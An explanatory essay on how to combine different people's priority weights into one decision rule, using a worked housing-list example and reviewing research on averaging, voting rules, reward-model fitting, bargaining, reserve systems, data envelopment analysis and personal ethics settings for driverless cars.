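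On the housing list, three groups each compare three pairs of applicants, which makes nine judgements. The mean produces the order Z, Y, X, which contradicts three of them, and no order contradicts fewer. The rescaled median produces X, Z, Y, which contradicts five. By the proposal's standard, the mean is therefore better here. But to declare weights in advance, the office needs some applicants, real or invented, to measure how decisions diverge, and the best weights may depend on which applicants it uses.

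Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, use several formulas instead of one. People state how far they are willing to move from their own weights, and a computer sorts them into groups that can agree within those limits. The method assumes that people most dislike moving on the criteria they care about most, so moving someone 10 points from a declared weight of 70 counts as nine times as great a loss as moving them 10 points from a declared weight of 10. With the same Dutch and European data, the researchers report substantially higher individual utilities than a single consensus achieves, as expected, since several formulas can always fit a population at least as closely as one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also describes a society by several sets of weights, and looks for sets that represent their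 members well and differ clearly from one another. Several formulas may describe what a population wants better than one does, but an office with one flat to allocate still has to produce a single list.

Another objection to averaging is that an office uses its formula again and again, so a group that loses slightly in the average may lose every decision. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask for a formula that agrees with each group on at least a proportional share of comparisons. A group with 30% of the people would agree with how the formula orders at least 30% of pairs in the long run. The mean fails this test when a majority and a minority have exactly opposite weights, because it then orders every pair as the majority would and the minority loses every comparison.

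Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each person's weights as a direction in space and picks the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's. They prove that it gives every group its proportional share over time if the applicants' ratings are spherically symmetric, which roughly means that the criteria are unrelated and equally spread out. No fixed formula can guarantee this on every list, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as lists get longer.

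For declared weights like those in the housing example, the angular mean changes little. It gives weights of about 39, 36 and 25, and Z still wins. Nobody can declare a negative weight, so no two people's directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and under the symmetry condition such people agree on at least half of all pairs. In practice, two people can still rank applicants in exactly opposite orders if the criteria conflict. Suppose that only need and waiting time count, and that each applicant's two ratings add up to 100. If 60% of people declare weights of 70 for need and 30 for waiting time, and the rest declare 30 for need and 70 for waiting time, the mean is 54 for need and 46 for waiting time. This formula ranks every list by need, which is the majority's order and the reverse of the minority's. No other fixed formula would divide the results between the two groups, because these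 applicants can be ranked only by need or by waiting time.

### Letting every formula vote

The alternative to merging is to let each person's formula vote on the cases. This approach, known as virtual democracy, goes back to Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail, and had 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people. The system works in four steps:

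1. People choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. A computer learns a model of each person's preferences.
3. It merges these into one model of the whole population.
4. When a dilemma arises, it uses the merged model to predict how people would rank the options, and applies a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under two standard random utility models, nearly all the common voting rules pick the same option. This result depends largely on the third step, which, according to Baharav and colleagues, merges people by averaging the parameters of their models. The voters in the fourth step are therefore imaginary people whose preferences vary around those of one average person, so it makes sense that different voting rules would pick the same option. In effect, the system applies a merged formula and then holds a vote that seldom changes the result. The system at 412 Food Rescue,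 by contrast, counted a vote from each participant's own model.

The choice of rule matters when the voters are separate. If each housing group votes only for its favourite, X, Y and Z tie with one vote each. The Borda count, an 18th-century rule that the food charity's system also used, is based on the whole ranking. With m candidates, it gives m − j points to the candidate in position j, so with three applicants the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0.

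| Group | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (X, Z, Y) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B (Y, Z, X) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C (Z, Y, X) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Z wins under the Borda count, as it does under the mean, but only the mean takes account of how far apart the scores are. Suppose X's rating for waiting time were 46 rather than 30. Group A would then prefer X to Z by 23.7 points, while B would prefer Z by 0.8 and C would prefer Z by 22.3. The mean would now put X ahead of Z, by 59.5 to 59.3, because A's margin is slightly larger than B's and C's combined. Under the Borda count, Z would still win with 4 points to X's 3. Which result is better depends on whether the gaps between scores measure anything real. People state the strength of their priorities only roughly, which is one reason to prefer a rule that uses only the order.

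Ranking methods such as the Borda count ignore the gaps between people's scores, which also limits the damage from extreme answers. *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) reports simulations in which groups misjudged the value of projects competing for a budget. When all projects cost the same, quadrupling the groups' errors hurt the Borda count less than any other method tested. But it performed worst when costs were unequal and errors were ordinary. Declared weights need this protection less than estimates of value with no upper limit, since nobody can put more than 100 points on a criterion.

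Under the Borda count, one applicant's place can depend on who else applies, which is a serious disadvantage for a housing office. Suppose two more people join the list, one rated 35, 85 and 25 and the other 30, 85 and 20. All three groups rank both of them below Y, but Group B ranks both above Z, so Y gains points on Z there and now wins by 9 points to 8. The flat goes to a different person, although nobody's weights have changed and neither newcomer had a chance of getting it. Under a merged formula, Y's and Z's scores would stay the same. Applicants could also calculate their own scores from a published formula, whereas under the Borda count they would need everybody's declarations and everybody else's ratings.

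The office can't avoid this by voting first and then publishing a formula that matches the result, because sometimes no formula matches. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example with three candidates rated 0, 1 and 2 on a single criterion. A weighted score can rank them only from highest to lowest rating or from lowest to highest, so it can't produce the other four possible orders, including those that put the middle candidate first.

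It is unclear how often the choice of rule matters in practice. Baharav and colleagues compared five rules, including the mean, the angular mean and the Borda count, on people's preferences about driverless cars, kidney patients and donated food. In the original data, people's weights were fairly similar, and every rule easily gave each group its proportional share. The rules performed differently only when the researchers selected participants who disagreed more. In those tests, the angular mean did substantially better than the ordinary mean and often better than the Borda count. A voting rule that adapts to each list did best, and its lead gives some idea of how much an office loses by committing to one fixed formula.

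### Fitting one formula to everybody's choices

An office could skip individual weights by collecting people's choices between pairs of applicants, pooling them and fitting a single formula to them. AI companies do much the same when they train language models on human feedback. They fit a scoring function, or reward model, to people's pooled choices between pairs of responses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examined how this method combines people's preferences when each person's view and the final score are both weighted sums of known features.

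The usual method chooses the weights that minimise a total penalty,

Σ n(a over b) × ln(1 + e^(S(b) − S(a))),

where n(a over b) is the number of people who prefer a to b, S is the fitted score and the sum covers all pairs. This is equivalent to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to everybody's answers as if they came from one person. Ge and colleagues tested it against two axioms from the theory of voting. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers a to b, the result ranks a above b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some formula can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the result is that ranking. They prove that the usual method can violate both, even if everybody answers every question without error. So can any other method in a broad family that uses convex penalties, meaning roughly that each further step in the wrong direction costs at least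 as much as the one before.

Their proof uses six candidates. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) needs only four, and its construction can be adapted to a housing list. Suppose two-thirds of people care only about need, one-third care only about waiting time, and everyone compares every pair of these applicants.

| Applicant | Need | Waiting time | Fitted score |
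|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90 | 25 | 0.59 |
| L | 40 | 30 | 0.14 |
| M | 31 | 85 | −0.29 |
| N | 30 | 80 | −0.27 |

Everyone prefers M to N because M is needier and has waited longer. The majority's order is K, L, M, N. But the fitted weights, 0.0084 for need and −0.0065 for waiting time, put N above M, which breaks both axioms.

The weight on waiting time is negative because choices don't show how strong a preference is. Two-thirds of people prefer L to N because of 10 points of need, and the same two-thirds prefer K to N because of 60 points. Since the majorities are equal, the method favors weights that give L and K similar leads over N. A weight on need high enough to put L well ahead of N would put K much too far ahead. Taking points off for waiting time gives L its lead with a smaller penalty, because N has waited much longer than L. M has waited even longer, so it loses more points than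 N and ends up ranked on the wrong side of it. This error adds almost nothing to the penalty because the ratings of M and N are so similar.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the general problem. When people disagree, some of them will object to any large difference in scores, so the penalty keeps the weights small. Small weights can't reflect every preference strongly, so the method favors the comparisons that affect the penalty most, which tend to be the common ones and those between very different cases. It may ignore a unanimous preference between two similar cases. Averaging the two groups' declared weights would avoid this problem. It gives 66.7 for need and 33.3 for waiting, and M stays above N. An office could also rule out negative weights, which would keep M above N here but would not prevent every violation.

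Ge and colleagues first considered rules that use only the majority preference between each pair of candidates. This secures majority consistency, but they prove that no such rule can guarantee Pareto optimality (PO) if its ranking must come from a weighted formula. They instead propose a rule called "leximax Copeland subject to PO". A candidate's Copeland score is the number of others it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that some formula could put there, given the places already filled and every unanimous preference. On the first housing list, Z beats both rivals and Y beats X, so the rule ranks them Z, Y, X. The office can then publish any weights that produce this order, such as the mean.

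The rule satisfies both axioms, and a computer can run it in a reasonable time. It needs to know only which candidate in each pair most people prefer and which preferences are unanimous, so an office could estimate these from a sample instead of collecting complete rankings from everyone. But the rule starts from a particular set of candidates, and many different weights may reproduce its ranking of them. An office that publishes its formula before anyone applies would have to run the rule on invented applicants and then choose among many sets of weights, which could treat the real applicants differently.

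Later work has tried to repair the usual method. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible scoring functions, including polynomials and small neural networks, don't remove the problem. Choosing the questions more carefully may help. If the two candidates in each pair always differ by the same amount, and the directions of those differences are evenly spread, a fitted weighted sum respects unanimity under idealised assumptions, though it can still go against a consistent majority. A housing office could use this result because it can invent the applicants it asks about. Nasipuri and colleagues found a correctable error in the proof by Ge and colleagues. They also calculate the smallest adjustments to individual candidates' scores that would satisfy both axioms. Adjusting individual scores would defeat the purpose of a published formula, but the researchers also use the adjustments to find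 better weights. On a dataset of real preferences, these weights broke the axioms 16% less often than the usual fit did.

Unanimity is rare in a large population, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, so the failure of Pareto optimality matters most when the votes come from a few groups or principles. Pooling can also hide disagreement, even in a large population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person is enough to find the candidate with the highest total welfare, but that no number of people answering one question each can reveal how widely their views are spread. An office that asks each person one question could therefore approximate the result of averaging everyone's weights, but it could not tell whether the population broadly agrees or is split between groups like A and B.

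## How can groups with opposed weights reach a compromise?

Before any compromise can begin, the office has to decide how to divide influence among the three housing groups. It could treat the groups as equals, give every person the same influence so that large groups count for more, or give more influence to people with more at stake. Suppose group A has 300 members and groups B and C have 100 each. If the office went by stake, suppose it would give shelter residents and long-waiting applicants 45% of the influence each, because they need homes, and neighbourhood residents 10%, because they already have them. Averaging the weights then produces a different winner under each of the three methods.

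| Influence of A, B and C | Need, waiting, ties | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By head count: 60, 20, 20 | 52, 30, 18 | 62 | 53.2 | 57.2 | X |
| Equal by group | 40, 36.7, 23.3 | 53.7 | 56 | 59.3 | Z |
| By stake: 45, 45, 10 | 43.5, 42.5, 14 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 55.6 | Y |

Group A can decide the result without a majority. If B and C have equal influence, X wins once A's share passes 48%.

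According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), averaging weights by group size lets a minority prevail in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, even if everyone is honest. The shortfall grows as the groups' weights diverge, but it is modest for declared weights. If 20% of people care only about need and 80% only about waiting time, the minority wins about 16% of disputed comparisons, provided that the two ratings are unrelated and equally spread. Baharav and colleagues proposed the angular mean to prevent this shortfall.

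If every group gets equal influence, the result depends on how the office divides people into groups. If it counted families and single people in the shelter as two groups, both with A's weights, shelter residents would hold half the influence and X would beat Z by 58.9 to 58. Basing influence on stake makes group size irrelevant, but someone has to judge whose stake is larger. The food charity 412 Food Rescue made such a judgement when it gave some groups a larger share of the vote than others.

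### Keeping each group's formula separate

Averaging the groups' weights can hide one group's serious objection, which is a reason to keep the weights separate. The transport researcher Cathy Macharis developed a method that does this, multi-actor multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA), in the early 2000s. Each group chooses its own criteria and weights. An analyst then scores the options separately for each group and sets the results side by side, so people can look for an option every group can accept.

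Macharis and Januarius (2010), in a paper on applying MAMCA to “difficult” transport projects, compared five options for completing Antwerp's ring road. One was the Flemish government's plan for a tunnel and a high bridge close to the city centre. Representatives of four groups each divided 100 points among their own criteria. The construction firms gave 50 points to profitability, while the city gave the most points, 27.5, to how far the road would divide and disfigure it.

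The government's plan ranked first for the firms, the government and the port, but last for the city, although the city's totals were close. It also ranked first overall when each group had equal influence, and stayed first when Macharis and Januarius cut the firms' share of the influence from 25% to 10% on the grounds that the firms had little power to negotiate. Relying only on the overall result would have meant building a bridge that about 60% of Antwerp's voters had just rejected in a referendum.

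In March 2010 the government kept the route but replaced the bridge with tunnels. This option was not among the five, so changing the weights could not have produced it. The separate results did show what a new option had to fix. The original plan scored well on mobility but badly on the barrier it would create, and when Macharis and Januarius swapped the city's weights on those two criteria, the plan moved from last place to first. But their study had no formal part in the decision, and its weights came from only eight interviews, in which two citizens' groups represented the city.

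In *Collaborative decision-making in sustainable mobility*, Huang, De Smet and colleagues (2020) argue against using an overall total because it loses information about individual groups. They calculate the smallest changes in the groups' weights that would make a given option every group's first choice. On the housing list, Z would come first for everyone if A moved about 18 points from need to ties and B moved just over 20 from waiting time to ties. These changes total 38 points, compared with 47 for Y and 50 for X, so Z is the easiest candidate to agree on.

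Even when the total change in weights is small, one group may have to change its weights a lot, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In their Oslo case, on goods deliveries, electric freight bikes could come first for all five groups, but only if one group moved two-thirds of its weight to other criteria. In Brussels, they recommended an option as a good consensus when three groups ranked it first and the other two ranked it in their bottom two places. That seems like too much disagreement to call a consensus. SSH CENTRE's information sheet on the method, *Multi Actor Multi Criteria Analysis* (2023), describes MAMCA as no substitute for a willingness to cooperate.

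### Bargaining from a fallback

The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule in 1950 that starts from what each group would get if no agreement were reached. It chooses the option with the largest product of gains over that fallback,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where uᵢ is the value of the option to group i and dᵢ is the value of its fallback. Nobody has to accept an option worth less than their fallback. Suppose that if the housing groups fail to agree, the flat will go to someone from another list whom all three score at 40.

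| Applicant | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 34.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 310.5 |
| Y | 9 | 34 | 5 | 1,530 |
| Z | 14 | 14 | 30 | 5,880 |

Z wins easily, because a product stays small if any group gains almost nothing. Unlike averaging, this rule doesn't require the office to assume that a point means as much to one group as to another. Doubling all of one group's scores, including its fallback, doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

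Its weakness is that the fallbacks can decide the result. If shelter residents had an alternative worth 55, they would refuse both Y and Z, and X would be the only applicant all three groups could accept. Their real alternative is probably the worst of the three groups'. With a fallback of 40, A's gain from X is 2.5 times its gain from Z, but with a fallback of 10 it is only 1.5 times, so A's preference for X has less effect on the product. An office that wants to help people in the weakest position should therefore be careful about using their real alternatives as fallbacks.

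*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) builds Nash's rule and several other compromise rules, including maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, into a framework for automated decisions. Maximin picks the action under which the worst-off group does best. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares the fraction of its greatest possible gain that each group would get, and picks the action whose smallest fraction is largest. Both rules would choose Z on the housing list.

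For each case, the framework predicts the outcome of every possible action and how much each group would value it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A compromise rule then picks an action. To choose this rule, the framework tests all the candidate rules on past data and takes the one with the highest weighted sum of results on measures such as accuracy, fairness and profit. The user sets these weights, so someone must still decide whose weights to use for the measures. Before adding up the results, the framework rescales them so that the best rule on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Adding a very poor rule to the test can therefore change which of the other rules it chooses.

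Vineis and colleagues tried the framework on two datasets. In the first, a bank, a loan applicant and a regulator had preferences about whether to grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. In the second, a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent had preferences about whether a family should receive home visits meant to improve an infant's cognitive test scores. Strategies with a single aim tended to do best on accuracy but worse on fairness between demographic groups, while the compromise rules did better across the range of measures. Better prediction models and more data raised accuracy and profit but had little effect on how the compromise rules compared. When the bank valued only loans it expected to be repaid in full, and the applicant wanted a loan regardless, performance and fairness conflicted more.

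No banks, borrowers or parents took part in the tests. The researchers simulated what each group would want, using simple assumptions and random noise, so the tests show that the method runs and how the rules differ, but not whether real groups would accept the results. In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the work, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei suggest showing users the full ranking of rules, which would at least give people something specific to discuss.

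### Negotiating face to face

People can also look for a compromise by talking. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people without AI expertise to decide how to judge the fairness of a credit-rating model. In a one-hour individual session, each person explored eight measures of fairness, picked a top three and explained why. The researchers then grouped people with different preferences into three teams of six and asked each team to reach a unanimous decision in a second one-hour session. One person missed the team session.

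The main disagreement was over two measures. Conditional statistical parity compares groups, requiring, for example, that men and women with the same type of job be equally likely to get a good rating. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's rating stay the same if only their gender or age were different.

The first team used majority votes to discard the less popular measures, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, they agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and to use counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained. Members of the second team took turns defending their choices, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote didn't help because they would accept only a unanimous result. They finally combined conditional statistical parity with two individual measures.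 The third team held a debate led by one advocate from each side and chose the same two measures as the first team, but in the opposite order.

A points vote would have had a different result. When Luo and colleagues gave 3, 2 and 1 points to the measures in each person's top three, conditional statistical parity won with 36 points, and the next measure got 23. The teams found a way to keep more than one measure by using each for a different purpose. A housing office could similarly use one group's weights to draw up a shortlist and another's to choose from it. If it used group A's weights for the shortlist, it would get X and Z, and would then choose Z using B's weights. If it used B's weights for the shortlist, it would get Y and Z, and would again choose Z using A's.

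The study probably makes agreement look easier than it would be for a housing list. The teams could add a second measure without giving anything up, whereas a point given to need has to come from another criterion, and only one applicant can have the flat. All the participants also took the borrower's side, so no team had to satisfy a bank. A few people dominated the third team's discussion, which may partly explain why their colleagues agreed.

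### Is the middle a compromise if nobody holds it?

No housing group declared weights of 40, 36.7 and 23.3, so a formula with those weights may seem to represent nobody. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues make this objection to any single consensus among people who differ greatly. A merged formula can also choose an applicant whom no group would have chosen. Suppose applicant V joins the list, rated 65 on need, 65 on waiting time and 50 on local ties. Groups A and B both give V 63.5 and C gives V 57.5, which makes V every group's second choice. But V wins under the average weights, with 61.5 to Z's 59.3.

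This is a failure only if the aim is to give some group its favourite. If the aim is a result everyone can live with, V is an excellent choice. No group scores V below 57.5, while Z gets 54 from two groups, and X and Y each get less than 50 from two. V would also win under Nash's rule with the fallback of 40. How each group rates the person who gets the flat matters more than the fact that nobody holds the average weights.

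The objection is stronger when the office uses the formula repeatedly. If every new list includes someone like V, each decision may be moderately acceptable to everyone, yet the office may never house anyone like X, the kind of person group A most wants to help.

### Sharing out the results

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues derive their group formulas by linking people whose weights are within each other's tolerance. At each step, people's weights move towards those of the people they are linked to, but their original preferences limit how far they move. A link breaks if the gap becomes too wide. With data on 876 residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, the strictest tolerance produced 45 groups, and looser ones produced eight, three and one. In the eight-group result, one group gave first place among six policies to becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy, and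 another put it last.

These groups can't simply be treated as parties to a negotiation. At the strictest tolerance, there was one large group and many tiny ones, often with a single member. The researchers also based the tolerances on the distances between people's answers, without asking residents how much they were willing to compromise. However, they suggest that several formulas could be used to adopt different policies in areas where different groups predominate.

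A housing office with several flats can go further and reserve some for each formula. In the earlier example, 60% of people favour need and 40% favour waiting time, and any merged formula makes one side lose every comparison because each applicant's two ratings add up to 100. If the office has ten flats, it can let six by the majority's formula and four by the minority's, a division that no compromise over the weights could produce.

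Reserves are not always better for everyone. If each group cares only about the sum of its scores for the people housed, no selection can be better for every group than the one with the highest average scores. Reserves have the advantage when people care about the overall pattern of who is housed. For example, the neighbourhood resident wants about half the local flats to go to people with local ties. Reserving half the flats would meet that wish, which can't be expressed through weights.

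Economists made a similar argument during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), almost all US state guidelines for rationing ventilators recommended point systems. Task forces in New York State and Minnesota could not find a version that fit their ethical principles, although a reserve system might have done so. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) traces the difficulty to using the same order of priority for every unit, and gives the example of reserving 20% or 40% of vaccines for people in deprived areas. Any doses left in the reserve would go to other people by the ordinary rules, so that none went unused, which *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) also requires.

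The order in which an office fills the categories can matter as much as their size. Suppose it reserves three of ten flats for local people, and two local applicants score high enough to get a flat anyway. If it allocates the seven unreserved flats first, those two get flats and three more local people get the reserved ones, for a total of five. If it allocates the reserved flats first, the same two applicants take two of them, leaving one for another local person, for a total of three. The vaccine proposal fills the reserve last, so that the reserve adds to what people in deprived areas would have received without it.

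The office must still decide how many flats each group's formula should control, and it can again divide them by head count, equally between groups or by stake. If it had only one flat to let at a time, it would have to use the formulas in turn, and whether X, Y or Z got this flat would depend on which group's formula was next.

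## What happens when each person is scored by their own weights?

A housing office could try to avoid the argument over weights by scoring each applicant with the weights that applicant chose. When X, Y and Z used their own groups' weights earlier, they scored 74.5, 74 and 70. But an applicant who can choose any weights does best by putting all 100 points on their highest rating, because moving weight from a lower rating to a higher one raises the total. X then scores 95 for need, Y 90 for waiting time and Z 90 for local ties, and X gets the flat for having the highest single rating on the list.

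Scoring each person by their own weights favors applicants who are rated very high on one criterion. Applicant V, rated 65, 65 and 50, won under the average weights because every group found V acceptable, but would come last under this method with a score of 65. The rating scales also matter more, because no shared weights determine how much need counts relative to waiting time. X's 95 beats Y's 90 only because of how the office defined a rating of 100 on each scale.

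### Giving everyone the benefit of the doubt

One established method lets everyone have their most favourable weights on purpose. Data envelopment analysis, which dates from 1978, compares the efficiency of organisations that turn several inputs into several outputs when nobody has reliable prices for them. Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2007), in *An Introduction to ‘Benefit of the Doubt’ Composite Indicators*, explain how to use it to rank countries. For each country c, a computer solves a linear programme:

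maximise Σ wᵢ y꜀ᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ yⱼᵢ ≤ 1 for every country j, and wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,

where yⱼᵢ is country j's result on indicator i. The weights need not add up to 100. Instead, the first condition scales them so that no country can score above 1, or 100%. A country scores 100% if some set of weights puts it first or joint first.

On the housing list, all three applicants score 100%, because each leads on one criterion. If a fourth applicant, T, joined with a rating of 45 on every criterion, T would score below 100% even with the weights that suit T best. Those weights are about 44 for need, 38 for waiting time and 18 for local ties. They give T 45 points and each of the other three 57.1, so T's score is 45 / 57.1, or 79%. Any other weights would put at least one of the others further ahead of T.

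T therefore can't blame the weights for losing. Cherchye and colleagues see this as a large part of the method's appeal, since governments that do badly in a ranking often attack its weights. The method also removes some of the scale designer's hidden power. Doubling every rating on a criterion changes nobody's score, because the weights adjust. But the designer could still erase the differences between long waits by rating every wait of more than two years at 100.

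Part of the justification doesn't carry over to a housing list. Cherchye and colleagues reason that a country's strong result in one area is a sign that the country gives that area priority, so it is fair to weight it heavily. But X did not choose to be in need, and Y's long wait is not a sign of how much Y thinks waiting should count. The guarantee is also limited, because it gives T a good explanation for losing to somebody but doesn't give Y a reason why X should have the flat.

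Ties at the top are common in real data too. Cherchye and colleagues applied the method to a United Nations index of technological achievement, which covers 34 countries and eight indicators, such as patents and years of schooling. Nine countries scored 100%, including New Zealand, which ranked 15th in the original index. A country that chooses its weights freely can also give zero weight to the indicators on which it does badly.

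### Limits on the weights

The usual remedy for zero weights is to limit the weights people can choose. For example, the housing office could require every applicant to put a minimum weight on each criterion.

| Minimum weight on each criterion | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 90 | 90 | X |
| 5% | 88 | 84.5 | 86 | X |
| 10% | 81 | 79 | 82 | Z |

The winner changes when the minimum passes 8.3%, so whoever sets the minimum can decide who gets the flat.

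Cherchye and colleagues argue that people can agree on limits more easily than on exact weights. The 21 experts they drew on gave income from royalties and licences weights ranging from 0 to 30%. But different limits drawn from the same experts' views gave very different results. When the limits preserved only the experts' average order of importance, Singapore kept its score of 100%. When the ratio between any two indicators' contributions had to stay within 25% of the ratio of the experts' average weights, Singapore fell to 8.65%.

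These falls happen because the limits apply to each indicator's contribution (its weight times the country's result) rather than to the weights themselves. If a country's result on one indicator is close to zero, that indicator can contribute very little, and the limits force the country's other contributions down in proportion. Limits that seem modest can therefore make one weak result decisive.

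### Cross-evaluation

Another remedy, called cross-evaluation, is to score each person with everyone's chosen weights, including their own, and average the results. Liu and Wang, two management researchers, credit the method to Sexton and colleagues and describe it as a way to separate candidates who tie at the top.

| Weights chosen by | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (all on need) | 95 | 40 | 50 |
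| Y (all on waiting time) | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Z (all on local ties) | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Average | 48.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

Z wins, and the scores are exactly what equal weights would give, because averaging the scores is the same as averaging the weights. Anderson, Hollingsworth and Inman (2001) prove a general version of this in *The Fixed Weighting Nature of a Cross-Evaluation Model*. They show that when there is only one input, as there is in effect here, cross-evaluation amounts to using a single fixed set of weights, which may still be unrealistic. The office is therefore using a merged formula again, and X can again complain that rivals supplied most of the weights.

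As under the Borda count, newcomers with no chance of winning can change the result. If two more people join whose highest rating is 60, for need, they too will put all their weight on need. The average weights become 60, 20 and 20, and X beats Z by 67 to 58.

Several sets of weights may also suit an applicant equally well. Under the benefit-of-the-doubt method, X scores 100% both with all the weight on need and with group A's weights of 70, 20 and 10. The choice between them doesn't change X's score, but Z gets 53% of X's total under the first set and 72% under the second. If the software reports whichever solution it finds first, that arbitrary choice can affect other people's averages. *A methodology for cross-evaluation in DEA* (Appa, Argyris and Williams, 2006) addresses this kind of problem with an approach that takes account of all the optimal weights.

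### A knob for self-driving cars

On a housing list, X's choice of weights can cost Z a flat. In a self-driving car, one person's weights could cost somebody else's life. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider a control that would let passengers decide in advance what their car should do if it could not avoid endangering someone. The simple version has an altruistic, an impartial and an egoistic setting. A continuous version puts a weight x on the passenger's life and 1 − x on the life of a third party, such as a pedestrian. The car then compares

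x × P(swerving kills the passenger) with (1 − x) × P(going straight kills the pedestrian)

and takes the course with the smaller product.

At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian's. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, the weighted risks are 0.30 and 0.36, and the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the second figure would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve. At x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should accept this, and would let each legal system limit how selfish a setting can be. They also expect selfish settings to raise insurance premiums.

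Contissa and colleagues defend the knob partly on legal grounds. Someone in mortal danger can often plead necessity for saving their own life, but a programmer who made the same choice in advance was never in danger and may not have that defence. Contissa's group also thinks many people would refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting.

Pedestrians can't choose a car's ethics setting, although it matters at least as much to them as to the passenger. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that nobody can presume a stranger's consent to die so that a passenger can live. Bracanović rejects compulsory settings on similar grounds, and thinks cars should not choose between lives.

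### Would personal settings leave everyone worse off?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued, in a paper published online in 2016, that personal settings lead to a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. As Bracanović recounts the argument, even people willing to sacrifice themselves would eventually choose selfish settings, because they would see selfish drivers taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller therefore want governments to require every car to minimise harm.

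In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides about their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example of three people in two cars, with one expected death under the compulsory setting and 1.5 under selfish ones. These figures fit a simple case in which one car carries two people and the other carries one, everyone is equally likely to be the one travelling alone, and chance determines which car chooses whose occupants die. If both cars minimise deaths, the lone traveller always dies. If both are selfish, either one or two people die, with equal probability. A person's own risk of death is then as follows.

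| Own setting | Others minimise deaths | Others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Selfish | 17% | 50% |

A selfish setting cuts a person's own risk by 17 percentage points in either column. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk rises from 33% to 50%.

The table assumes that people care only about their own survival, and the dilemma can disappear if they don't. Personal and compulsory settings differ only when someone is travelling alone and their car's setting decides the outcome, so the choice is between one life and two. Anyone who values a stranger's life at more than half their own will save the two. On the knob, that is any x below two-thirds, including the 0.6 in the example above. If everyone cared that much, personal settings would produce the same result as the compulsory one.

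Concern for particular people can have the opposite effect. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. When asked which car they would buy, 23% of the British and 16% of the Japanese participants chose one that always saves its occupants. The shares rose to 57% and 40% when participants imagined that a young relative would often be a passenger. This setting puts pedestrians in the same danger whether the owner chooses it out of selfishness or to protect a child.

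It is hard to tell how much people care about strangers in this situation. In every study reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants thought it morally better for cars to sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. But *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* cites survey results in which willingness to buy, on a scale up to 100, was 50 for a car that protected the buyer and their family and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In a poll that Bracanović cites, 64% said they would let even a child die to save themselves.

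de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the prediction that everyone ends up selfish. They asked 200 people to program a car that must either hit a wall, with a 90% risk of serious injury to the driver, or hit five pedestrians. Participants chose the wall more often if they had heard that most people did so, but many chose it even after hearing that few did. In another of the experiments, 111 people set the level of risk to the pedestrians at which the car should turn into the wall. On average, the level was below the driver's own risk. This sounds generous, but with five pedestrians, someone who valued their own life four times as much as a stranger's could give the same answer, and that person would be selfish in the three-person example.

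Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and the "other drivers" were a computer script. Still, the results count against the claim that selfishness must win. They also suggest that drivers copy one another, in which case selfish settings could spread as easily as generous ones.

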